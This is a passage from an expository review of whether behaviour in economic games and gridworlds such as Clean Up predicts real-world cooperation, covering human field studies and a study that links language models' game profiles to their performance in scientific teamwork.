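Matrix games are also easier to repeat exactly, because a paper can print the payoffs and instructions in full. A gridworld has many more details that could affect the result, so repeating a gridworld study requires the original code. For example, SocialJax takes most of its environments from Melting Pot but uses different layouts and gives its agents a grid of numbers instead of an image.

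In experiments with people, the biggest drawback of a spatial environment may be that it yields fewer independent observations. The 120 participants in the Clean Up experiment provided only 24, one per group, because everyone in a group affected everyone else. In a one-shot game where nobody sees another player's choice before making their own, the same 120 people would provide 120 independent choices.

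## Does behaviour in either test predict behaviour outside it?

Much of this research is meant to help with real fisheries, forests and teams, so it matters whether those who cooperate in a test also cooperate elsewhere. Economists have checked this many times for economic games, with mixed results, and a 2026 study checks it for language models. Researchers justify gridworlds mostly by their resemblance to real situations, which doesn't guarantee that gridworlds predict how people act in those situations.

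### Resemblance and prediction

Ecological realism is the degree to which a test contains the features of the situation it represents, while external validity is the degree to which behaviour in the test predicts behaviour outside it. Clean Up has a river and an orchard, but if a player's score depends mainly on practice with video games, the score will be a poor predictor of how that person treats a real river. A public goods game doesn't resemble a forest, but behaviour in the game could still predict a forest's condition if both depend on people's willingness to cooperate when others do.

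A test can also predict some things and not others. If everyone gave half as much outside the laboratory as in it, a game would overstate average giving but still rank people correctly by generosity. Researchers at the Dutch fishing pond compared average levels of cooperation, while most of the studies below test whether people who are more generous in a game are also more generous elsewhere. Someone planning a policy may only want to know whether a change that raises cooperation in the test would also raise it in the world.

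### Six doubts about laboratory games

In 2007, the economists Steven Levitt and John List gave several reasons to doubt that people behave outside the laboratory as they do in these games. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) lists six, which appear below with an assessment of whether a gridworld such as Clean Up would help.

| Reason for doubt | Would a gridworld help? |
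|---|---|
| Participants know that researchers are watching them | No |
| Their choices are unlikely to stay anonymous | No |
| Context matters, and experimenters can't fully control it | Partly, if the map supplies the right context |
| The stakes differ from those in real life | No |
| Participants differ from the people in the real situation | No, and the controls may favour people who play video games |
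| The choices and the time horizon are artificially narrow | Yes for choices, but an episode still lasts only minutes |

Adding a map mainly helps with the last of these problems. To address the others, researchers have to change who takes part, what participants stand to gain, and whether they know they are in an experiment.

Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that experiments usually test general principles, so they don't have to resemble any particular setting. He also argued that when researchers had matched a laboratory experiment closely to a field setting, the results usually agreed. His first point is a good defence of comparing the dictator game with the ultimatum game to learn about fear of refusal. It is less useful to someone who wants to use a game to predict which people or AI models will work well together.

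### Seven games and five requests

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested 363 people in London, mostly current and former students, in three sessions during one week. In the first session, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity. In the second, they played seven one-shot games: two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and a public goods game. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. After the third session, each participant left with £30 in cash and met a research assistant, who made one of five requests.

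| Request | People | Share who helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The researchers compared eight game decisions with these five behaviours and with the three kinds of donation combined. Only one of the 48 correlations was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. It was between the amount people sent in the trust game and their gifts to the children's charity.

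About two thirds of the correlations between pairs of game decisions were significant, so the decisions weren't random. Three of the eight decisions also correlated with people's reports of their past behaviour, though none of these correlations was above 0.2.

The experiment had little chance of detecting a weak relationship. With 50 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.14, the researchers would detect it only about one time in six with 50 people, and slightly less than half the time with the 180 people in the combined donation results. The box-carrying results are especially uninformative because only six people refused. But a correlation of 0.5 would probably have been detected, so the results are good evidence against a strong relationship.

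A true correlation of 0.14 is a realistic assumption. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), the published version of the study, adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7% of the correlations in that meta-analysis were significant and that the average was 0.14. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the differences between people.

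Even this average may be too high. Of the 26 earlier studies that the working paper classifies, 7 found a relationship, 5 found none and 14 had mixed results, but researchers are more likely to submit and publish positive findings, and they have a lot of freedom in choosing what to compare. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that a game's defenders can easily find an analogy to any behaviour it predicts and say that it was never meant to predict the rest. They reviewed 52 papers in leading economics journals, which related their games to 46 different settings, from tipping to military action. Of the nine papers that named a setting for public goods games, only one mentioned environmental policy.

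### Forests and fisheries

Some studies of people who share a natural resource are more encouraging. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They measured conditional cooperation in an experiment, surveyed how much effort people put into monitoring the forest, and compared both with the state of the forest.

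Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. With 49 groups, a simple correlation would have to be about 0.28 to be significant, twice the average in the meta-analysis. Rustagi and his co-authors also found that conditional cooperators enforced cooperation largely by spending their own time monitoring the forest. The experiment could therefore predict how well a group did even though success depended on monitoring that took place in the forest.

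Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez count Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt's 2011 study of Brazilian fishers among the positive ones. Fishers who contributed more in a public goods game exploited their fishing grounds less. So did fishers who were more patient in a separate experiment on whether to receive money sooner or later. Patience did not predict contributions to the public good, which makes sense because nothing in that game grows back. Contributions in a game can therefore predict restraint without capturing patience, one of the reasons for it. In a test with a stock that regrows, such as Commons Harvest or a repeated game without a map, both cooperation and patience could affect behaviour.

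Several differences could explain why these studies succeeded where the London experiment failed. A public goods game resembles sharing a forest more than any of the London games resembles carrying a box. The state of a forest also reflects many decisions by many people, while the London researchers recorded one response to one request. The resource users also knew the real situation well, so the game may have reminded them of it, as it reminded the Orma of a *harambee*.

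Local rules may also affect how well a game predicts behaviour. In *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, groups had the best forest outcomes only when they had both formal rules on using the forest and cooperative values. If that is generally true, even a game that measures cooperative values perfectly will predict well only in places with suitable rules. Two sound field studies could then disagree even if they used the same game.

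Causation might also run the other way, because people whose group has managed a forest well have good reason to expect cooperation from others. The paper on rules and values accounts for earlier differences between groups and for how they formed, so reverse causation is less likely to explain its result. A more direct test would measure cooperation in new groups and inspect their forests ten years later.

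### Making a game more like the field

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether more realistic games better predict behaviour outside them. They recruited 440 people from a university pool in Barcelona and had most of them play one or two of four versions of the dictator game, with about €5 to divide. A few days later, participants received €15 for their time and then passed a woman collecting for a charity in a university square. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

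Each version after the first added one feature of the encounter in the square. The second and third donation figures come from the reported differences between versions.

| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Give to another participant | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Give to a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Give earned money to a charity | 0.58 | −0.04 |
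| Give earned money to a charity, in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Replacing the other participant with a charity made the game look more like the encounter with the collector in the square but did not improve its prediction of giving there. People were generous with money the experimenters had handed them, including some who later gave nothing in the square. The game predicted giving much better when participants had to earn the money by typing sequences of characters. Meeting the collector face to face improved prediction only slightly more, and that improvement could easily be due to chance.

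None of the versions predicted interest in volunteering, and the two most realistic ones had correlations close to zero. The games aren't the only reason, because donating in the square and showing interest in volunteering were themselves almost uncorrelated (0.02 among the 366 people with complete results). If one generous act outside the laboratory doesn't predict another, we can't expect a game to measure a general generosity that predicts both.

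The figure of 0.65 is impressive, but the last version of the game closely resembles the behaviour it predicts. In both, a woman with a bucket asks for charity donations in almost the same words. This makes the game more useful for planning a charity collection than for studying how people share a river.

Designers of gridworlds can't tell by looking which features help a game predict behaviour outside it. Clean Up's river, orchard and the long walk between them make it more realistic than a payoff table, but they will improve predictions about a real irrigation system only if the same things determine people's behaviour in both. The most important feature might be something else, such as whether the players earned what they could lose.

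### Single acts and habits

Some of the weak correlations may reflect noisy measurements. A person might refuse to lend a phone because they are late, or give nothing in a game because they misread the screen. If chance affects both measurements independently, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{game}}\;\rho_{\text{field}}}$$

where each ρ is a measurement's reliability, the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Averaging *k* equally good measurements raises reliability from ρ to

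$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the true correlation between behaviour in the games and behaviour outside the laboratory is 0.5, one game has a reliability of 0.5 and one outside act has a reliability of 0.2 (all invented figures). The observed correlation between one game and one act is then only 0.16. Averaging over seven games and 14 acts raises it to 0.41, even though the true correlation is unchanged.

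In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had participants record their helpful and generous acts for 14 days and play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but they predicted behaviour much better when the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, also combined choices from many trials and compared them with reports of donations, commuting and environmental behaviour. Both studies relied on participants' own reports of their everyday behaviour. Someone who likes to appear generous might give more in a game and also report more good deeds, which would make the games seem more predictive than they are.

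A player in a gridworld takes about 1,000 actions in an episode, which might give gridworlds an advantage over one-shot games, but these actions are not independent measurements because they depend partly on what the other players do. If two players start cleaning early, a third may spend the whole episode in the orchard, even though that player might have cleaned a great deal in another group. In the human Clean Up experiment, each person had the same four partners throughout, so each person's record partly reflects those partners. Researchers who want to predict how individuals behave elsewhere would do better to reshuffle the groups after every episode.

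### From economic games to scientific teamwork

Researchers can test the same AI model thousands of times, and they can run both the game and the later task on a computer. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) does this with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Each model first played six economic games, usually as ten copies in two groups of five. Four of these were a public goods game, a collective-risk game like the one described earlier, a game about taking from a common pool, and a version of the common-pool game with fines. In the fifth, the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. The sixth, the O-ring game, multiplies the players' contributions together, so one player who contributes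 nothing reduces the team's output to zero.

The same models then worked in four scientific teams of two or three agents. The agents took turns preparing a dataset, building a statistical model, evaluating it and writing a report, and they shared one budget for the text they read and wrote. The four tasks included finding faults in sensor readings and detecting changes in animal populations. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

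The researchers linked the two sets of results with a model in two parts. The first allows for noise in the game results:

$$\bar y_{ig} \sim \mathcal N(\theta_{ig},\, \mathrm{SE}_{ig}^2)$$

Here $\bar y_{ig}$ is model *i*'s average behaviour in game *g*, and $\theta_{ig}$ is the average it would have over unlimited games. The second part predicts the score of model *i* under condition *k*:

$$y_{ik} \sim \mathcal N(\alpha + \beta^{\top}\theta_i + \gamma^{\top}x_k + \delta^{\top}b_i,\; \tau^2)$$

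The conditions *x* include the task, the budget and the size of the teams. The controls *b* include the model's size, whether it is a reasoning model, and its results on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and general knowledge. The coefficients β therefore measure how much the games predict after controlling for these measures of ability.

The table gives the change in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each behaviour. All the 95% intervals exclude zero except the one for completeness in the plain common-pool game.

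| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, weakest link | 0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution, collective risk | 0.002 | 0.013 | −0.023 |
| Amount withdrawn, O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Amount taken, common pool | −0.065 | 0.651 | 0.043 |
| Amount taken, common pool with fines | 0.020 | −0.520 | 0.311 |
| Contribution to own group, public goods | −0.052 | 0.151 | −0.268 |

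Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile predicts how well it performs in a team, but the table doesn't show that more cooperative models do better in general. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but their reports were less complete and of lower quality. Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

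The O-ring result is the most consistent but hard to interpret. Players withdraw units from a shared pool to improve their own work, and they pay for each unit. If all ten withdraw 6, both teams just succeed and everyone earns 14. If all withdraw 5, both teams fail and everyone loses 5. If all withdraw 10, the teams succeed but everyone earns only 10. Withdrawing more is therefore cooperative up to 6 and wasteful beyond it. Kumar and colleagues interpret the negative coefficients as evidence that conserving resources helps. This interpretation makes sense only if the less successful models were mostly withdrawing more than 6.

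In the regression predicting quality, the two common-pool games have large coefficients with opposite signs. This often happens when two predictors measure nearly the same thing, because the coefficients then depend on small differences between them. Kumar and colleagues instead take the contrast as evidence that models differ in how they respond to possible punishment. They could test this with a single predictor, the change in each model's behaviour when fines become available.

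The intervals may also be too narrow. The analysis has 3,473 observations but only 41 models, and a model's game results are the same in all of its roughly 85 observations. The equation has no term for whatever else makes one model consistently better than another. If such differences caused 20% of the unexplained variation (an invented figure), the intervals for the game coefficients should be wider by a factor of about

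$$\sqrt{1 + 84\times 0.2} \approx 4.2$$

The O-ring results for quality and completeness would easily survive this, but the link between weakest-link effort and accuracy would not. Fitting a regression to 40 of the models and predicting the remaining one would be a better test of whether the games can help someone choose a model.

The study's controls for ability are a strength, but they are incomplete. The agents had to call software tools to run code and pass files to one another, and a model that is bad at this will leave reports unfinished however cooperative it is. The scientific task also isn't clearly a social dilemma. All the agents share the goal of making the project succeed, and none of them gains by using up the budget, so a model that wastes money on long messages may be wordy rather than selfish.

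When Kumar and colleagues prompted models to reason about what other players in a game were thinking, the models played closer to the best outcome for the group. In the scientific teams, which did a real task, the same kind of prompt made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. A developer who chose prompts by their results in the games would have expected a larger benefit.

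Kumar and colleagues report that the games are faster to run by a median factor of 67 and use fewer tokens by a median factor of 38. They also give a comparison with a smaller gap, in which one round of all six games takes 1.5 minutes and one scientific project takes 10.4 minutes. A reliable profile needs about 20 rounds, which take half an hour, about as long as three projects.

The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the strongest systems. If the strongest models all play a game the same way, as the newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas nearly did, the game can't help anyone choose between them, even if it helps with smaller models.

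*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested cooperation in a range of new situations. Entrants built language-model agents without knowing the final scenarios or the other players. The scenarios, all described in text, included haggling and collective action by workers. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Success in the contest is better evidence of flexibility than success in a single game, but it doesn't show how an agent would behave in a real workplace.

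### The evidence for gridworlds

Hertz and colleagues argue that researchers can adjust a simulated environment until it closely matches a real system of people and resources, then use it to test how interventions might affect behaviour. This would be very useful to someone managing a fishery. But they assume that an intervention that works in the simulation will also work in the fishery, and a close match in appearance doesn't establish that.

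The main experiments with people on Clean Up and the harvesting grid report what players did in the game, but not how they behaved elsewhere. Research on learning agents mostly compares agents within the same environment or tests them with unfamiliar partners, as in Melting Pot. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that gridworld behaviour predicts behaviour in another setting, for people or for AI. Evidence that economic games predict behaviour elsewhere is weak and disputed, but there is hardly any such evidence for gridworlds.

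The closest thing to evidence that behaviour in a spatial environment predicts behaviour outside it is that groups on Janssen's harvesting grid agreed on where and when to harvest, as people in long-lasting fisheries do. This is encouraging, but researchers already knew the fisheries' rules when they designed the experiment. A correct prediction of something nobody had yet observed, such as which of two fishing communities would divide its waters into territories, would be more convincing.

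Researchers could test gridworlds the same way as economic games. A team could ask groups of forest users to play both a public goods game and a harvesting game on a shared grid, then see which better predicts the state of their forests. The grid would be worth its extra cost only if it improved on the prediction from the public goods game alone. Each person would first need to pass a single-player skill test.

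Most of the data on language models already exist. Researchers could have Kumar and colleagues' 41 models play Clean Up and Commons Harvest, using a menu of tasks like Mao and Perrault's, and add the results to the regression.

Testing whether an intervention's effect carries over would take a different experiment. For the effect of identifying players in Clean Up, an office could choose half of its shared kitchens at random, put up a display in each showing who has cleaned it, and after a month compare how clean they are with the other half.
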